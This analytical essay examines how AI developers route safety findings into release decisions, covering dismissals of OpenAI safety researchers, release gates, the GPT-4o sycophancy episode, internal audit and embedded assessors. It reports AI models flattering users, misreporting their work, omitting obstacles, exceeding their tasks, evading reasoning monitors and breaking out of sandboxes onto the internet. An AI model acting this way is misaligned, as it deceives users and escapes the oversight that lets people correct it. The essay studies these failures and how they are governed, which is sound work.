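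The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say it never explained in writing what it thought they had mishandled. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI for that investigation. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

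Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for recruitment and had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier. She said she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company did object to.

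The three safety researchers OpenAI fired had all raised concerns about safety. Korbak and Balesni had warned that new model designs could make a model's reasoning harder to follow, and Korbak believes his warnings led to his dismissal. Balesni said the three were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). But they had criticised the company in public for some time without being fired. In a post quoted by thezvi, who leans towards the researchers' side, Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

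The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI may have found messages that it can't describe without revealing the secrets in them, and a company can have a sound reason to dismiss someone who is also an inconvenient critic. But a broad rule on sensitive information can also serve as a pretext, because almost anyone who works with outside evaluators will handle such information. OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

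On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, warning that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak later said current staff had told him they were afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. This is second-hand evidence from people in a dispute with the company, and frightened employees are unlikely to confirm it publicly. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to say by 13 November what the three had shared, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

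### Why unclear rules silence testers

The warning about silence could be right whichever side is telling the truth about the dismissals, because in both cases a tester's safest response is to say less. An OpenAI tester knows that three colleagues who worked on safety lost their jobs, and that at least two of them had dealt closely with outside safety researchers. If the company's account is correct, the three did something seriously wrong, but the tester doesn't know what it was and can't be sure of avoiding it. If the researchers are correct, even authorised work can end in dismissal.

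Employees could find it hard to tell what they were allowed to discuss with Greenblatt, because that could depend on both the subject and the channel. METR hired him to help read the records of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's own messaging system as well as on Signal. Balesni said he had permission to discuss a model design proposal with Greenblatt once he had removed the company's secrets. OpenAI's investigators later named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, which he denies.

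An invented calculation shows how a small uncertainty can change a tester's behaviour. Suppose that a tester talks to an outside evaluator 50 times a year, and thinks each conversation has a 1 in 500 chance of leading to dismissal. If these chances are independent, the yearly risk is:

1 − 0.998^50 ≈ 0.10

By having only five conversations, the tester can reduce it to about 1 per cent:

1 − 0.998^5 ≈ 0.01

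The tester hasn't hidden anything or broken a promise, but 45 conversations don't happen, and some of them might have revealed a fault. The tester will probably drop the informal ones first, though early warnings often come from them.

Findings can also go unshared inside the company. A tester who isn't sure whether a finding about a model's design counts as sensitive information may think it risky to send it to a colleague on another team. The tester may then tell only their manager, who becomes the one person able to pass it on.

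OpenAI could make its rules clearer without publishing details of the three cases. In their letter, the researchers asked it to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. A useful rule would list what staff may share, with whom and on which channels, and name someone who can answer questions quickly and in writing. Employees could then show the written answer if anyone objected later.

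In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR staff access similar to an employee's. It introduced a rule that its employees should share information with them except in certain categories, including model architectures (the internal designs of models), which the company considers especially likely to leak.

OpenAI's own programme for outside assessors, announced in November, takes a narrower approach. OpenAI approves certain employees in advance to talk to Apollo Research, one of the assessors. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other staff. But an employee with a complaint about a manager may not want the company to know about the conversation before it starts.

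Anthropic's rule also has a gap. The OpenAI researchers worried mainly that new architectures would hide a model's reasoning, and an Anthropic employee with the same worry could not discuss the details with METR. But the employee would know this in advance and could look for another route, such as a confidential report to the board.

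## From finding to decision: advice, vetoes and release gates

Even when a finding reaches the right person, that person has to weigh it against their other goals. Suppose a company is three weeks from launching a new gas boiler, and its test unit finds that carbon monoxide builds up in the room when leaves partly block the flue. The head of the boiler division has read the report and believes it. What happens next depends largely on how much power the unit has.

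### From advice to a veto

If the unit can only advise, the division head may launch despite the testers' warnings. Advice takes little effort to give, so testers can offer it early and often, even about problems they only suspect. But nobody has to record a decision to reject it, so a year later it may be impossible to tell whether the division head weighed the danger or forgot about it.

Some units have a right to be heard before the decision. Under the older weapons statute, the Pentagon could not order a major weapon in quantity until DOT&E's Director had reported on its operational tests. Such a rule keeps the evidence from arriving too late, but it also lets a slow unit delay a sound product. An executive can also listen to the findings with no intention of changing the plan.

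The unit has a stronger power if anyone who overrules it must explain why in writing. The division head would have to sign something like "We accept this risk because few flues become blocked." The explanation takes an hour to write, and some people will change their minds when they see it written down. The unit can also check the reason later against the number of blocked flues that engineers find. Lawyers tend to dislike these documents because a court may read them, and managers may sign the same stock paragraph every time.

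A unit with the power to refer cases upward can take a dispute over the boiler to the chief executive or the board. This uses the time of people who know little about flues, and the division head may resent it. If the unit refers every dispute, the chief executive and the board will soon lose patience with it.

A testing unit with a veto can stop a launch. A veto is the best protection against a manager who ignores a clear danger, but it puts pressure on the testers. A division head who can't overrule a finding can still try to change it by arguing that the test was too harsh, asking for a friendlier tester or getting the pass mark moved. Boeing's delegated inspectors had something close to a veto, since the company needed their approval to deliver an aircraft, and they came under personal pressure.

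A veto can also make testers slower to speak. Suppose that postponing the boiler costs £1 million and a fatal leak would cost the company £20 million. On money alone, the company should wait if the chance p of a leak satisfies:

p × 20 > 1, so p > 0.05

A tester who only advises can report a suspicion that has a one in ten chance of being right and let someone else decide, but one who can block a release, and will be blamed for a needless delay, may want to be nearly certain first. The developing team may also check its own work less carefully, since the testing unit becomes responsible for anything it lets through.

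One way round this is to let the unit give advice on any issue, but veto a product only for faults the company has defined in advance, such as carbon monoxide above a set level. The Navy's SUBSAFE programme works somewhat like this, because a separate technical authority decides on exceptions to written requirements. A tester who enforces a limit that someone else set is harder to accuse of being difficult. But the limits cover only the faults somebody anticipated.

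### Effective challenge in banks

Whether a finding changes a decision depends only partly on the testing unit's formal powers. SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk from the Federal Reserve and the OCC, asked banks for "effective challenge" of their models, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. It said that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

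Suppose a bank uses a model that underestimates how many self-employed borrowers will default. The bank's validator needs competence to notice the error. She also needs the right incentives, because if her bonus rises with the volume of lending, she may decide that the problem is small. The guidance linked good incentives to separation from the developers, well-designed pay and the bank's culture. Finally, she needs influence, or the bank won't act on her findings, even if her work is excellent.

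The regulators attributed influence to explicit authority, standing within the bank and support from senior management. An organisation chart shows only the first. A respected validator who can only advise may get more models changed than a junior one who has a formal veto but is afraid to use it.

Non-binding guidance replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026, so a bank can now drop effective challenge without supervisory criticism. The three conditions are still a good way to examine a decision that went wrong, including one at an AI developer.

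### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, even though some of the company's expert testers had doubts about it, according to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and some relied on it for very personal advice.

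OpenAI had made several changes that each looked good separately. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward in training, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, the company ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results were generally good. It also ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users and looking at their ratings and usage. These users seemed to like it.

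Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related subjects such as emotional reliance, but its pre-launch checks included no test for sycophancy.

OpenAI's managers had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few testers' impressions. They launched it, mainly because of the positive signs from users. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Willison (2025), a software developer, thought the biggest mistake was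 putting the results of automated tests and A/B tests ahead of the testers' judgement.

The testers lacked influence, though they were competent and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they had a reason to keep quiet. A bad enough result in the company's safety evaluations could block a launch, but those evaluations mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and false statements more to track progress than to block a launch, and the people doing vibe checks could only advise.

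A favourable number is also more practical for managers than a tester's unease. They can compare it with the last release and set a pass mark in advance. If the launch goes badly, they can point to the number, whereas a manager who delays a launch because of a feeling has no evidence to show. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, describes how hard it is to identify what is wrong with an odd model, and puts the number of signals that OpenAI checks before a release in the hundreds. A vague doubt is easily lost among so many. Morton Thiokol's engineers had a similar problem the night before Challenger's launch, when they struggled to put a figure on the danger of cold.

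But most of those signals had no bearing on what worried the testers. Suppose that 1 update in 20 has a serious fault in its behaviour, and that testers feel uneasy about 80 per cent of the faulty updates and 30 per cent of the sound ones. If they feel uneasy, the chance of a fault is:

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 0.12

Now suppose that users like the update in an A/B test. If people enjoy flattery, a sycophantic update will do at least as well in this test as a sound one, so the good result should not reduce the 12 per cent chance of a fault. Managers are then choosing between a short delay and a one in eight chance of giving a faulty model to 500 million people. The delay is probably worth it, but it will prove unnecessary seven times out of eight, and managers who remember the unnecessary delays may start to ignore the warnings.

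OpenAI wrote its account after it knew the outcome. It did not say how many testers had doubts, who made the decision, or how often testers had been uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Without that last figure, it is hard to judge how bad the decision was at the time.

OpenAI promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch. It would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release, even if the A/B tests looked good and the only evidence was an indirect measurement or a tester's impression. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its checks and planned early trials with volunteers for some releases. The new policy gave testers' impressions more weight, but OpenAI did not say how strong an impression had to be to block a release, or who would judge it.

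### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI did hold back a model because of its behaviour. It said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in-house tests had found the model misled users more than its predecessor did, sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and went beyond its task without checking first. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model would use outside tools when this was unsafe.

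InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was also better than earlier models at writing and at handling long tasks without human help. OpenAI had made it less "lazy", meaning less likely to slack off when a task got difficult. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between this persistence and keeping the model within its limits. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on reporting its work to users.

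This time the testers could say what was wrong and support it with test results, so managers did not have to act on a feeling. The decision was also easier to defend than it would have been in 2025. OpenAI had just halted training of its most capable models after another escape, politicians were asking about the Hugging Face break-in, and customers already had GPT-6 Astra. We can't tell how much each of these mattered.

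Jain explained the decision, but the press accounts don't show whether it was Jain's or that of the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee. The difference matters because OpenAI's evaluators have a powerful ally if the head of safety systems can stop a release alone, but if executives merely accepted good advice, they can reject it next time. The accounts also include no scores or pass mark.

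The missing scores became more important on November 17, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after it dropped GPT-6.1 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). InfoCity reports that OpenAI had planned to train new models from GPT-6.1's base, but it is unclear whether GPT-6.2 is one of them. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting" its work.

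OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this problem, titled "Blocker Deception", which sounds close to one of the reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. Perhaps GPT-6.2 was much less dishonest, perhaps the decisive problem with GPT-6.1 was that it exceeded its authority, or perhaps OpenAI lowered its standard for release. Outsiders would need results for both models on the same tests to find out.

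The tests themselves may be getting less reliable. thezvi also quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that scored better in a test also tended to behave better in real use. A release gate that relies on such tests can therefore still help in choosing between two models, even if the tests give inaccurate estimates of how often either will misbehave.

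### OpenAI's three stages

The day after it released GPT-6.2, OpenAI published a fuller description of its gates, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model goes through three stages: research, internal use by employees, and external use by customers. It needs a safety review to move to the next one. During research, OpenAI relies most on monitoring and on sealed environments without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Once employees use a model for practical work, it can reach much more, including the internet, the company's messages and its code, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI then depends more on the model's own good behaviour and on limits built into the surrounding system.

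The middle gate would cover cases like one OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which it had pulled back an unreleased model over safety concerns. According to Transformer, the model had been told to keep its benchmark results private, but it hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly on GitHub. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute says that several practices for managing such early risks have fallen behind.

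Training needs a gate too. On 20 September a model in training used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to reach a public chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the run stopped only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a "control room" that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, IT之家 reports. If staff spent most of that time deciding what to do, a faster switch will help only if someone on duty has the authority to use it without asking an executive first.

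Eight days after the escape, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it. Ideally, these would amount to a safety case of the kind used in aviation or nuclear power, a full argument with evidence about a system's risks. Like SUBSAFE, a safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, so its gates require less for now.

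The wording on who decides is looser. OpenAI says that its judgements at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. "May" lets managers pass a model without asking the group, whose advice is not binding anyway. But the committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI (2025).

It would help to know how often anyone has used these powers. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that puts growth and speed above safety. The allegation is untested, but the case could produce records showing which warnings managers accepted or overruled.

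### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's gates

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had reached a dangerous level of capability and whether its safeguards were good enough. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 around regular risk reports and public plans for improving safety. Broadly, it moved from fixed conditions for each level of capability towards a written argument about overall risk. An argument can cover dangers that nobody listed in advance, but evaluators will find it harder to show that a model has failed.

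The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before external launch. That version extended the reviews to large-scale internal use of models that are very good at AI research, a narrower requirement than OpenAI's gate between research and internal use. Much of the evidence comes from automated tests and specialist teams that red team the models by hand, as Kumari describes.

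In all three companies, evaluators supply the evidence, and executives or directors decide. The evaluators face less pressure than they would if they held a veto, but they depend heavily on the rules for what counts as a failure, and the same executives can usually change those rules.

### How a gate weakens

OpenAI's rules have changed a good deal since its first Preparedness Framework in 2023. That framework used four levels of risk, and OpenAI would release only models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). Models had to score "high" or below for development to continue.

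OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the levels to two, High and Critical. The company may now release a model at either level if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and a Critical model also needs such safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, with stronger protections (*Safety overview*, 2026).

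It would be unfair to conclude that OpenAI released a model its 2023 rules would have banned. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while today's levels describe what a model can do before them. But "sufficiently" is now the crucial word, and an evaluator will find it harder to prove that safeguards are insufficient than to show that a score is above medium. (The old score also involved judgement, so the difference is one of degree.)

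The 2025 rewrite of OpenAI's framework also made it harder to track vague risks, because a tracked risk must now be measurable, among other criteria. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would address it partly through its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Ten days later it finished rolling out the sycophantic GPT-4o, though the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. The episode shows that a written principle achieves little if no pre-launch test is based on it, although the old persuasion category would probably not have caught the problem either.

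A pass mark can also slip without anyone rewriting it. Suppose that a company compares each model with the last one and accepts a result up to 10 per cent worse, because the difference seems too small to matter. After seven such releases, the rate of bad behaviour will have nearly doubled:

1.1^7 ≈ 1.95

OpenAI's public remarks about GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 compare each model with a predecessor. OpenAI may well have fixed limits too, and publishing them would show that its standards aren't slipping from one release to the next.

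Exceptions are another weakness, even when they are reasonable. OpenAI's first framework gave the Safety Advisory Group a fast-track process for emergencies. A company needs one because urgent repairs can't wait for a long committee review, but a competitor's launch can also feel like an emergency. OpenAI has said since 2025 that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce any change and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

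Late evidence weakens a release gate because stopping a launch becomes more expensive. If delaying the boiler costs £1 million, the company should wait when the chance of a leak is above 5 per cent. Once the factory has built thousands of boilers and shops have advertised them, the same delay might cost £4 million, which raises the threshold to 20 per cent. A finding that would have stopped the launch in spring may not stop it in autumn, though the boiler is just as dangerous. Testers will also have less evidence to offer if the project's delays have cut into their testing time.

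### Anthropic's pause commitment

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), Anthropic committed to pausing training if its models' dangerous abilities became too great for its safeguards. It dropped this commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

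Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace. The careful developer would fall behind, lose influence over how the industry behaves, and have no frontier models of its own for safety research, while others would build the dangerous models anyway. The company also thought that one developer could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. This is a serious argument, and if Anthropic expected to break its promise under pressure, it was more honest to change it openly.

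But if three developers that are about equally advanced adopt the same condition, and their evaluators all find the same danger, none has to pause, because none has a significant lead. The condition also depends on how advanced competitors' unreleased models are, which Anthropic can only estimate. It works best if developers or governments agree to slow down together. Rai notes that in September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI joined others in calling for a slower pace of development.

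The change also affects Anthropic's evaluators. Under the old policy, a finding that the safeguards were inadequate was, on paper, enough to stop training. Now, even if the evaluators convince the company that they are right about the model, training can continue because of a separate judgment about competitors, a subject on which the evaluators have no special knowledge.

Anthropic's 2023 commitment was never as binding as a law, because the company wrote it and could rewrite it. Anthropic has also shown that it can stop without such a commitment, as it did when it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer of 2026. OpenAI gave up a planned release that autumn. But both companies acted after their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The 2023 commitment was meant for dangers that evaluators had found but that had not yet harmed anyone, when managers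 are much harder to persuade to stop.

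## Who checks the testers: internal audit and embedded assessors

A test unit may report no serious faults because the products are good or because careless testing missed their faults, and colleagues who see only its reports can't tell which. The unit may have too few staff to test properly, or a head who hopes for a job in the developing team. Sometimes the testers themselves don't know that their tests are flawed, like the engineers at Newport who trusted a faulty depth recorder for years.

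An auditor from outside a testing unit can learn a good deal about its work without repeating the tests. At a company that makes smoke alarms, for example, she could compare the alarms on sale with those the unit has tested. She could slip in an alarm with a disabled sensor and see whether the testers notice. She could also compare a few reports with the original notes, and ask what happened to the careers of testers who delayed a launch. But if she works for the head of testing, she has to judge her own boss's work, as does a tester who works for the developers.

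### The three lines model

Many companies use the three lines model, which Schuett describes as especially popular in finance. The first line is the people who provide the product or service and remain responsible for managing its risks. The second line is specialists who help and monitor them and challenge their decisions. The third line is internal audit, which stays out of the company's core operations and tells the board how well the other two lines are working. Outside auditors and regulators provide a further check.

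At an AI developer, the researchers who train a model and the managers who release it belong to the first line. A safety evaluation team mostly belongs to the second, because it advises them and tries to show where they are wrong. Internal auditors would check that the team had tested the version the company released, that nobody had quietly changed the pass mark, and that serious findings had reached the people who decide. They would then report to the board, normally without retesting the model themselves.

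These lines can overlap. If evaluators build a filter and then test it, they are doing first-line work and checking their own work. OpenAI put safety and research under one executive in 2026, so its first and second lines now answer to the same person. Its Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders, so it can't serve as a third line. A third line would report to the board's Safety and Security Committee, whose members can hardly read thousands of test transcripts themselves. Adding lines also creates a risk that each group will assume another has already checked.

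### Schuett's case and its limits

Schuett argues that AI developers need internal audit because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, and because the companies did not seem to follow best practice in managing risk. Auditors could identify practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger than management does, and receive complaints from whistleblowers. An employee who was unsure what she could safely tell an outside evaluator could then ask someone who did not work for her manager.

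Some studies link internal audit with better financial results, stronger controls and less fraud. However, well-run companies may simply be more likely to have good auditors, and the studies did not cover AI developers.

Schuett concedes three limits. Internal audit can slow down evaluators, who may have only days to test a model and would have to spend some of that time answering auditors' questions. Senior management can also capture the auditors, who may formally report to the board but still depend on executives for information, office space and perhaps their next job. Finally, audit works only if the auditors can recognise a bad practice. Someone trained to check signatures and access lists could approve an evaluation in which the model had detected that it was being tested.

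The third limit seems the most serious for AI, because few people understand these evaluations and most of those who do already work for a developer or an outside evaluator. Schuett accepts that internal audit may not be enough, but thinks companies "should not skip this obvious first step".

### Hiring auditors from inside or outside

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to staff the function. A company can employ all its auditors, hire an outside firm, or have its own chief audit executive bring in outside specialists.

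Employees are the easiest to trust with secrets, but the company controls their careers. An outside firm looks more independent, though it may want its contract renewed, and it could leak the secrets it receives. With the combined approach, the company can give each specialist only the information the work requires. A biologist could examine the tests for help with pathogens without learning anything about the model's design. The researchers think this allows more flexibility over access while preserving independence. But the approach relies heavily on the chief audit executive, who could choose undemanding specialists or give them undemanding questions.

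The best choice also depends on what the auditors examine. Gomez and colleagues distinguish between audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's governance, and rate them by judgement rather than measurement. In their view, checking a model's dangerous abilities gives the most direct evidence, but it is expensive, needs scarce experts and can delay a release. The results also go out of date quickly as people find new ways round the safeguards. Logs, access controls and monitoring change more slowly, and ordinary IT auditors already have many of the skills needed to check them. Governance, such as who may overrule a release gate, changes slowest and costs least to audit.

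The cheaper audits could still find important faults. For example, an auditor who checked the settings on each of Anthropic's platforms might have noticed within weeks that the biological weapons filters were missing.

Timing is another difficulty. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model comes out about every 110 days. An annual audit would therefore cover:

365 ÷ 110 ≈ 3.3 releases

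The company could have tested two more models in the same way before the auditors found a fault in how it tested the first. More frequent audits would help but take up more of the evaluators' time.

The European Union's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to make someone responsible for assessing how they manage the most serious risks. That person's results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The code leaves open whether that person works for the company.

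### OpenAI's four agreements

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works for a time inside a company with access to some of its internal systems. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give such assessors access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Ten days later OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that would give the company time to fix problems before anyone made them public, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

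Most of their work concerns alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend.

| Assessor | Main subject | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Code, training data and records, checkpoints, monitoring systems |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
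| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems |

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether training rewards a model for undermining its developers' control, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the model, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. They can query model checkpoints and study records of training runs, including the rewards. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unflattering.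 OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names.

Apollo will publish two reports. It can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to say so, according to thezvi, who quotes the terms.

The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or have a grudge. But an engineer might tell Apollo that a monitor was off for a weekend. If OpenAI won't confirm it and the logs are outside the agreed scope, Apollo can report only that the company declined to confirm something, and readers won't know whether the matter was trivial.

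Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the pilot. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will work on site for six weeks from early December. They can read the models' raw reasoning and use some of their own tests. OpenAI will pay for computing and equipment but not for the work. OpenAI will decide whether to grant any requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

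Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a large gap, because the models that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July were unreleased. However, the Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report, and Transluce can take a dispute to it directly. This makes Transluce rather like a third line, with access to directors who can delay a release.

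The other two agreements are less like audits. METR can choose its own priorities within the training run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have agreed only in principle on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems, although it also plans to publish what it learns. thezvi compares this to contract work. An organisation that helps to debug a training run is a poor choice to judge the result, even though its help may be very useful.

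Apollo's and Transluce's terms are still better in some ways than those of a trial last summer, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, whose devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could not disclose what OpenAI had removed, whereas Apollo and Transluce can both explain how redactions affect their conclusions.

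### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) criticises OpenAI's power to approve assessors and choose whom they interview.

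OpenAI replies that embedded assessment has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the assessors will have deep access to the models and tools that matter most for the safety claims they are testing. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a longer assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models.

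Much of OpenAI's caution is reasonable, because it would be careless to let strangers near its most valuable secrets without checking them first. OpenAI's choice of interviewees is harder to justify, because managers may leave out the employees who know about a problem. An assessor could instead pick names from a staff list, and OpenAI could object to particular people for stated reasons.

thezvi raises a more basic objection, which is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. This is the main job of a third line. Apollo may show that a model is trustworthy, and Transluce that the tests are good, while managers still ignore the results when a launch is close. The later work with Transluce should cover part of this, since it will look at how results affect decisions about releases.

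*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from GovAI, the research centre where Schuett works, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months. OpenAI has not yet done what Altman promised, either by that standard or by the ordinary meaning of "employee-like". But it has made a useful start, and two months was not long to arrange it.

### Anthropic's version

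By mid-October, Anthropic had given six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly without revealing the redacted information, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

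Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outsiders could publish. Only METR has this level of access so far. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's permission to publish. Evaluators at a middle level will be able to publish without permission but will have less access than METR.

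UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's authority and independence. A bank examiner has legal powers and the bank can't choose another one, whereas Anthropic selected METR and admitted it voluntarily. However, Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate, which would remove one obvious conflict of interest.

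Six people also can't read everything. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. The Hugging Face investigation had the same problem on a smaller scale. According to Mother Jones, the three researchers had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which often missed important details or were wrong. More access can make this worse unless the assessors also get more people or a narrower task.

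### What insiders and outsiders can find

An in-house tester may remember that a model failed the same test in March, or know which engineer to ask about an odd result. Outsiders rarely know these things, but they are more likely to question an assumption that everyone inside shares, and they don't depend on the company's managers for promotion. In the summer trial, two outsiders found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring that the company hadn't known about, though they needed its code and some help from its staff.

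The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes between checking how a developer assessed its model and assessing the model again with independent methods. Checking the developer's work is cheaper and can reveal a careless procedure or an unsupported conclusion, but a new assessment is better at finding what the developer never thought to test.

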